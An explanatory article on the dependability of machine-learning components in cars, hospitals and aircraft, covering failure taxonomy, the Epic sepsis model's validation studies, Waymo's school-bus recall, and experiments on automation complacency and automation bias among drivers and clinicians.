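# Dependability of machine-learning systems in safety-critical use, and how people come to rely on them

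## What dependability means, and why a device that almost always works can be dangerous

A system is dependable if people are justified in relying on it. Engineers have studied dependability for decades in telephone exchanges, railways, aircraft and power stations, where a failure can cut off a city or kill people. Manufacturers now build machine-learning software into cars, medical devices and aircraft. This software gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody wrote down the rules it follows. It can also work so well that its users stop checking it.

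In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in Communications of the ACM, the software engineering pioneer David Parnas wrote that some AI programs "almost always work and are dangerous because we learn to depend ...". When such a program fails, its users may not notice, and even those who do may be unready to carry on without it. What follows covers how these devices fail, how people stop checking them, and what happens to people who can no longer manage alone. It then covers the methods engineers have for making a device dependable and showing that it is, and Parnas's view that a machine should be judged by whether it performs a well-defined task.

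Some of the opinions in Parnas's column have aged badly. He described character recognition as an unsolved problem and saw no reason to think artificial neural networks were a practical way to solve problems. His warning does not depend on those opinions, and if anything it gets stronger as devices improve, because people learn to check a device that fails every morning but learn not to check one that fails every few years. He also limited the warning to uses where the answer matters, which excludes a personal assistant that does no harm when it replies "I don't understand".

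### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary, developed through an effort that began with a joint committee in 1980. It first defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Its second definition adds a criterion, that a dependable system avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so a dependable system may still occasionally fail. Dependability covers reliability (the service continues correctly), availability (the service is ready when someone wants it) and safety (nothing catastrophic happens to users or surroundings), among other attributes. These attributes can conflict. For example, a car that won't start is very safe but unavailable.

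A failure is a departure from the behaviour that the system's purpose requires. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a car that steers and brakes for itself is driving on a motorway at night, and a broken-down car is standing in its lane. The software that interprets the camera image misreads the stopped car as part of the background, which is the fault. The moving car's internal model of the road now contains an empty lane, which is the error. As a result, the car does not brake, which is the failure.

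The chain can be longer. Avizienis and colleagues point out that a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The misreading is therefore a failure of the camera software, with an earlier cause of its own, perhaps a shortage of unlit cars among the training images. Such a fault can lie dormant for years until the right scene activates it. Not every error leads to a failure. If the driver happens to change lanes for an exit, the wrong model has no effect and nobody learns that it was wrong. Avizienis and colleagues call an undetected error "latent" and a failure that comes without a warning "unsignaled". Parnas's unnoticed failure is usually unsignaled. A warning mechanism would help, but it can fail too, by staying silent or by raising a false alarm, and reducing one of these often increases the other.

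A device can also meet its written specification and still fail because the specification left something out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also describe "system failures", in which components that each work as required interact in a way nobody foresaw. Their examples include the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS. They say these failures often arise because engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate operators, and overlooked the wider social setting. Parnas's warning concerns what the device and its user do together, so applying it requires a boundary that includes at least the user.

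### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The camera software in the example would typically be one. It is a long calculation, with a very large number of adjustable values, that turns the brightness values of an image into an answer such as "car, 80 metres ahead". Developers collect images in which people have marked the cars, rather than writing down what a stopped car looks like. A training program runs the calculation on these images, compares the answers with the marks, and shifts the adjustable values slightly to make the answers less wrong. After many repetitions the answers are mostly right, including on images outside the training set.

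Parnas describes learning as simply using collected data to improve later performance. His example is a box that a fellow student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964 to play penny-matching, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The box stored its opponent's past moves and played as if their patterns would probably recur. It consistently beat the students, but anyone who knew how it worked could beat it.

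Modern learned components do far more than Dupchak's box, but they too depend on the data they learned from. A component trained mostly on moving traffic in daylight has learned little that applies to an unlit car standing still at night. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such components are hard to vouch for, because developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment, over a large but limited set of examples, and the result is opaque. An inspector can read every adjustable value in a component and still not know what it will do with the next image.

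### Avoiding, tolerating and managing failure

Engineers can interrupt the chain from fault to failure at different points. Fault avoidance aims to keep faults out through rigorous design and checking, so that no error arises. In fault tolerance, designers assume that some faults will get through, and the system detects and corrects the resulting error before anything goes wrong outside the system. In failure management, designers accept that some failures will happen too, so they try to make those failures safe and plan for recovery. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a faulty train that stops has failed safely, and the operator takes it out of service. A crash is an unsafe failure, and recovering from it may mean an expensive revision of the signalling system. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word "resilience" for recovery from unsafe failures.

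For the car in the example, avoidance would mean camera software that never misreads a stopped car. Tolerance might mean a radar that detects the stopped car and triggers the brakes even when the camera software misreads it. Under failure management, a car whose software could no longer interpret the road would switch on its hazard lights and pull over.

Bloomfield and Rushby judge that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for learned components, because engineers do not currently understand how these components work internally well enough. They prefer fault tolerance, in which simpler and better-understood parts guard the learned ones. However, a guard can detect an error only if somebody has first stated exactly what counts as safe. They also see a place for resilience where society can accept some failures and learn from them, but not where the harm would be irreversible. Other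 researchers put more effort into training and examining the learned component itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in that work too, because a guard on a self-driving car must itself perceive the road, which usually takes another learned component.

### How rare a failure has to be

Engineers express how dependable a device must be as a limit on how often it may fail. They count failures per demand for devices that act only occasionally, such as an emergency brake, and per hour for devices that run continuously. The table converts these rates into everyday terms. For the rate per demand, it assumes that each car meets one stopped vehicle a day, and for the hourly rates, that each car drives for one hour a day.

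| Failure rate | One car fails about once in | A million such cars fail about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands (10⁻³) | 2.7 years | 1,000 times a day |
| 1 in a million hours (10⁻⁶) | 2,700 years | once a day |
| 1 in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷) | 27,000 years | once in 10 days |
| 1 in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸) | 270,000 years | once in 100 days |
| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹) | 2.7 million years | once in 2.7 years |

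The first row matters most for Parnas's warning. A driver whose car misses one stopped vehicle in a thousand can go nearly three years without seeing it happen, and will reasonably say the car always brakes. The manufacturer, with a million of the same cars on the road, has a thousand misses a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the assurance that supports a rate of 10⁻³ as weak, 10⁻⁶ as modest and 10⁻⁹ as strong. For cars, they start from American roads, where about 40,000 people die each year and the rate of fatal accidents is a little over 10 per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer would have one death per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 3 in 100 million hours, which they round to 10⁻⁷ per hour. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. Herbert Diess, a former chief executive of Volkswagen, has said that Germany has some 3,200 traffic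 deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the target should be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers, which is at least as strict as the standard for airliners. Targets in the car industry can already be close to this. One driver-assistance engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

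Aviation has the strictest figure in the table. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects during the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type. An "extremely remote" failure may occur a few times in that span. All the airplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about an hour and a half, so preventing catastrophic failures over that whole span requires a rate of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low, because it would take too many hours. The limit applies only to catastrophic failures, so a cabin light may fail far more often.

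### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People rely on a device when they act on its output, or leave a task to it, without checking independently. Trust is closer to a judgement than an action. Avizienis and colleagues define it as "accepted dependence", and allow that people may accept the dependence without thinking, or even unwillingly when they have no alternative. A device is trustworthy if it deserves reliance, whether or not anyone relies on it.

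The distinctions matter because the three do not always occur together. A driver may trust her car and still watch the road. A clinic with only one scanner may rely on it even though the staff distrust it. Avizienis and colleagues also suggest inferring trust from behavior, since the less someone prepares for a device's failures, the more that person is trusting it. By that measure, a hospital that has thrown away its paper forms trusts its computers a great deal, whatever its managers might say in a survey.

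Avizienis and colleagues found dependability and trustworthiness essentially equivalent in their goals. Bloomfield and Rushby confirm that dependability engineers treat the words as synonyms, but note that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for the property they want and "trustworthiness" for the means of getting it. The sections below use "dependability" for the engineering property, and "trustworthiness" only to contrast being trustworthy with being trusted.

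### Operational design domains and Level 2 driving

No device should be relied on in all conditions. Parnas asked developers to document the conditions in which a program applies, and held that a truly trustworthy program warns its users when they use it outside those conditions. For vehicles, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that one feature might suit traffic jams on freeways, and another a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The same idea applies to a diagnostic program designed for certain patients and scanners.

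The international standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes them in plain terms. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 feature, also called partial automation, can control both in some circumstances, but the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the limited conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system can drive in all conditions.

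At Level 2, the design relies on the driver for fault tolerance. If the camera software misses a stopped car, the driver is supposed to see it and brake. But the levels describe the roles that a design assigns, not how people behave. Under the ISO/SAE standard, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free Level 2 mode was travelling at 74.7 miles an hour on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it struck a Honda stopped in its lane and killed the Honda's driver. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), found no record that either the Ford's driver or the car itself braked or steered before the impact. They concluded that the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system,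 and had come to rely too heavily on the automation.

The car had behaved partly as Ford intended. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because signs and overpasses can look like stopped vehicles, and braking hard for a sign is also dangerous. The separate emergency brake did not have this cut-off, but it needed high confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford told the investigators that it did not expect current systems to reach that confidence in such conditions. Yet the hands-free mode was available on that road, at that speed, at night. The owner's manual contained general warnings about the cruise control's limits, but did not mention the one at 65 miles an hour.

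## How learned components fail

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes self-driving cars in which a perception system builds a model of the road layout and of other road users, pedestrians and obstructions, and a separate action system uses that model to choose what the car does next. In the example of the car that misread a broken-down vehicle as background, the software that controlled the brakes worked correctly, because the model it received showed an empty lane, where the car should keep its speed.

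A thermostat can read the temperature directly from a sensor, but a vehicle's perception system has to infer that there is a stopped car 80 metres ahead. It uses learned components to do this from camera images and laser measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this inherently difficult because it means reasoning backwards from an effect (the image) to its cause (the object). Different scenes can produce nearly the same image, such as a real bus and a life-size photograph of a bus on the side of a lorry.

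Better planning cannot make up for an inaccurate model of the road. If the model shows an empty lane where a car has stopped, even a perfect plan based on that model will end in a collision. A separate check on the plan will miss the error if it uses the same model. A similar problem arises in hospitals when staff act on a risk score that a program has calculated inaccurately from a patient's records.

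### Errors in ordinary conditions

A learned component can be wrong even on the kind of input its developers built it for, because training does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The developers may also have trained it towards a target that differs from what its users need. A wrong answer looks like any other to the user, and when the component misses a problem, the user sees nothing.

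The best-documented medical case is a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

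In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. Their measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the cases, whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

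Singh traced the gap to two choices Epic made during development. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. A score that rises just after a doctor orders antibiotics counts as a success in the developer's test but tells the doctor nothing new. The Michigan team therefore left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at the same university, and her colleagues also suspect that some of the model's input data reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis, because patients don't get blood cultures until they show symptoms (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection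 may be cribbing doctors*, 2024).

Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he considered Epic's definition the wrong one for patients and hospitals. The model came close to meeting its specification but did not meet the requirement that the specification was supposed to capture.

About three years passed between the release and the published test. Bedside clinicians had little chance of noticing the problem sooner, because neither a missed case nor a healthy patient produces an alert. Researchers found it only by going back through the records and working out independently who had had sepsis, and when.

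Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

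False alarms remain a problem. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To identify patients who would develop it within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. This test, too, appeared more than three years after the release. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

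### Averages that hide failures

Errors are rarely spread evenly across inputs. A component may do badly on one kind of input because it is inherently harder or because the training data contained few examples of it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends training data that match the real task in the kinds of input and how common each kind is. This is sensible, but it means that conditions that are rare in use will also be rare in the training data.

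Suppose that a car's camera software makes a mistake on 1 input in 1,000, and that all its mistakes happen in heavy rain at night, which makes up 0.2% of its inputs. Out of a million inputs, 2,000 would come from heavy rain at night, and the software would get 1,000 of those wrong. It would make no mistakes on the other 998,000.

| Condition | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at night | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
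| Everything else | 998,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All conditions | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The overall rate is the average of the separate rates, each weighted by how common its condition is: 0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0 = 0.001. This figure is correct, but it doesn't describe any driver's experience. A driver who stays at home on rainy nights never sees an error, while for one caught in the rain, the software is wrong half the time until the rain stops. Someone who knows only the average will expect errors to be rare and isolated.

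Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object for this reason to the common practice of treating every use of a learned component as a trial with the same chance of failure. They propose dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with low wind by day, and estimating the chance of failure separately for each. When they applied this to software that detects pedestrians and other objects in road images, they found weak spots that the single figure had hidden, and situations with too little evidence to draw any conclusion. The method depends on someone identifying the right situations. If nobody lists rain as a condition, errors in rain are again averaged with the rest.

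The second version of the Epic model shows the effect in real data. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing its scores to the staff. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among all the patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, and 0.74 among those whom emergency staff had put in the most urgent category. Although 18% of the most urgent patients had sepsis, they made up only 0.6% of visits, so they barely affected the overall figure.

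Part of this drop comes from the measure itself. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and it is much easier to rank a gravely ill patient above someone with a sprained ankle than above another gravely ill patient. Alerts were also no less likely to be right in the urgent group, because sepsis was more common there. But staff need help ranking gravely ill patients against each other, and 0.89 does not measure how well the system does that.

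The first version of the Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the four-site test of the second version, the two sites with the highest rates of sepsis had the lowest AUROCs. A hospital that treats the sickest patients therefore cannot assume that another hospital's results will apply to it.

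### Outside the domain without a warning

A learned component produces an output for any input in the right format, even one unlike its training data, and that output can look just as definite as any other. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Without one, the user gets no sign that the device has left its operational design domain.

The domain may depend on something less obvious than the weather or the location. The second version of the Epic model calculates a score every 15 minutes for every patient in the hospital. During the first hour of a patient's visit, the score is unreliable unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count. Epic found this in its own tests and recommends discarding such scores. Because a score is just a number between 0 and 100, users can't tell from the score alone whether it is reliable.

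At the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that first hour, before any blood count was available. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left these patients out of their results. This tests the model fairly within its domain, but a hospital has to treat everyone who arrives. At the University of Michigan, where the share was 30%, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. Counting the excluded patients as missed would lower this to about 42%.

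### Drift

Most learned components stop learning before they go into use, but the conditions they work in keep changing. A hospital buys a new scanner, a city repaints its roads, or a different mix of patients arrives. The device's answers slowly get worse, though it otherwise looks and behaves as it always has.

In the rain example, the overall error rate can rise without any change to the software. If the car's owner moves to a wetter region and heavy rain at night goes from 0.2% of inputs to 2%, the error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

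A component that keeps learning in use could adapt to such changes, but Adelard points out that someone would have to show in advance that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard thinks this is infeasible in most cases and assumes that components stay fixed in use.

The first Epic model is an obvious candidate for drift, because more than 100 organisations were still using it ten years after the last of its original training data. The age of the data may partly explain the model's poor result in Michigan, but the researchers there also used a different hospital and a different definition of sepsis, so the size of the age effect is unknown. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version for drift by calculating its accuracy each week, and found none. They followed it for only five and a half months, which is long enough to detect a sudden change but not a slow one.

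A device can also cause drift by changing what its users do. Researchers usually identify sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient may then count as a sepsis case, and the alert will look correct. Wong and colleagues say this kind of problem is widely recognised but has no standard solution. In their study, the rate of sepsis stayed at its historical level after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small there.

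### New faults after an update

Developers can correct drift and other faults by updating the software, but an update can introduce new faults. A changed part may work well in isolation and still disrupt an unchanged part. The user then sees a familiar device with a good record do something it has never done before.

After a software update, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes drove on when they should have waited for a school bus, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In the several American cities where Waymo runs its taxis, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The update, dated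 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

A car that really is in a bus's way should move aside, but this car's model of the situation was wrong, and its plan followed from that model. Waymo does not say how much of the new prediction method was learned from data. It says the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. This change stops the planning software from acting on the mistaken prediction but does not necessarily correct the prediction.

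NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car with no human operator on board approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

### One fault in every car

When all the cars in a fleet run the same software, a failure in one is evidence about every car, unlike a mistake by an individual human driver. NHTSA reasoned this way when it opened its investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses on 17 October 2025, after one reported incident. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the regulator judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Waymo's cars all ran the same software, so the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo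 estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

A passenger would have seen at most one strange manoeuvre, so only people who collected reports could see the pattern. Several groups did so at about the same time. Waymo's monitoring recorded a car passing a school bus on 22 September, and the company later identified this as the first known event. A television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus, and media coverage prompted the federal investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, eventually documented 19 violations.

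Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The release had reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so the fault went unexplained for roughly two to six weeks. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and had updated every car by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. Sharing software helped because one correction could reach the whole fleet in under two weeks. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

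But the Austin district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo maintained that its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus as students were boarding, on a dry road in clear daylight. This time the failure involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"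 The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

Here the person who was supposed to resolve the software's uncertainty made the error, so changing the software's priorities would not have prevented it. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in a December 2025 letter (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*), to explain the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed.

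On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, and it was still open later that month. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the fix. The new investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026).

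Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. NHTSA's "majority" is a count, not a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while later incidents had much longer to accumulate, so the fix may have made each encounter with a school bus considerably safer even if most incidents came after it. Waymo's figure could miss violations, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the authorities pursue it. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Possible causes include a remnant of the August fault, mistakes by remote assistants, and an unidentified fault.

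## Why people stop checking a reliable device, and what that does to safety

Many designs rely on a person, such as a Level 2 driver or a hospital nurse, to catch a learned component's errors. An error then does harm only if the person misses it, so safety depends on both how often the component errs and how often the person fails to notice. People tend to watch a component less closely the better it works, which makes them more likely to miss the errors it does make.

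Psychologists distinguish two forms of the problem. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than is needed to catch its failures, as when a driver studies the navigation screen while the car steers. It mostly affects people who supervise a running system. Automation bias affects people who make decisions with a machine's help, and it means following the machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

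### Why checking comes to look pointless

Checking takes time and attention, and it helps only when the device has failed. Suppose one check takes five seconds. If the device fails once in 10 uses, a user who checks every output spends 50 seconds for each failure found. That rises to 83 minutes if the device fails once in 1,000 uses, and to nearly seven hours if it fails once in 5,000. Catching a failure prevents as much harm in the last case as in the first, but it takes 500 times as much checking.

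The user does not know the failure rate and has to guess it from experience. One textbook method, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes no prior knowledge of the rate. After *n* correct outputs and no wrong ones, it gives a chance of 1 in *n* + 2 that the next output is wrong. That is 1 in 10 after eight correct outputs and 1 in 1,000 after 998. A user can therefore reasonably see slightly less value in checking after each correct output.

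However, users who check less also see fewer failures. If a radiologist and her software both miss a cancer, she will think the software correctly cleared a healthy patient, perhaps until the cancer causes symptoms a year later. She therefore remembers the software as having a better record than it does, and the gap widens as she checks less.

Limited attention also makes checking hard for people who want to do it. Since the 1940s, laboratory experiments have shown that people who watch a display for rare signals begin to miss more of them within half an hour. Most users of automated devices also have other work, which is often why they have the device. A nurse has nothing to do for a program that is working properly, so her attention goes to her other patients, who need her help. Some of this is sensible, and an outsider can't tell where it becomes complacency without knowing how often the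 device fails and how bad the failures are.

### Experiments on monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

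After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine had a varying rate. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was always poor, so predictability seems to matter as well as quality. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention.

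A routine that fails often enough for researchers to count its failures within half an hour is much less reliable than real aircraft equipment, so later experiments used a single failure. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman found that people doing demanding tasks were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays, with only one failure across three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired participants' monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system. They did worst on the displays that demanded the most thought.

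Participants also trusted the system more as its reliability rose, while their monitoring declined. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, had reported that people who trusted automation more, and those who used it more often, monitored less well overall. Trust may cause poor monitoring, but high reliability could also produce both the trust and the poor monitoring.

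A short test of a new device will underestimate how many failures people miss once they are used to it. Someone trying out a car for an afternoon is probably about as attentive as they will ever be with it, and would miss more failures after a year of uneventful driving.

Telling people to be careful does not seem to solve the problem. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that both experts and beginners become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which also affects teams, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent it either. They explained both complacency and automation bias largely by where people direct their attention. Their conclusion does not cover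 devices that monitor the driver and intervene when attention lapses.

### Wrong advice from a machine

In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had actually written the ratings themselves, making the first 10 correct to establish the product's credibility and 12 of the next 40 wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

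| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got over half the cases wrong. Some of the gap in the table between right and wrong suggestions may come from right suggestions raising the scores. Sánchez adds that products in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. He thinks the experiment proves that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice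 but doesn't measure how often it misleads them at work.

Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. The AI had marked something harmless in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

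In these two experiments, doctors could question the machine's wrong answer, but when a machine misses something, it gives them no answer to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib and colleagues (2026) studied such misses by having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpret 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result suggests that readers take the absence of a prompt as a sign that there is no cancer.

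Advice from a language model can mislead doctors too. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult a model's suggestions if they wished. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so the course did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

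Users may also sense that advice is doubtful and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, with AI recommendations that were wrong in 11 of them. The participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point trust scale, yet accepted half of them. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly, so they had plenty of warning that the AI was often wrong. Most were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses, and none had a real patient to examine.

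People can also rely too much on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A hospital that replaced its software with a confident colleague might therefore have much the same problem, though one colleague would advise far fewer doctors than a program installed in hundreds of hospitals.

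### Ignoring good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite problem. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not in which cases.

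The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, whereas they would have scored 79% if they had always copied the AI. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong, and the AI never gave one, but many dermatologists clearly passed up useful help.

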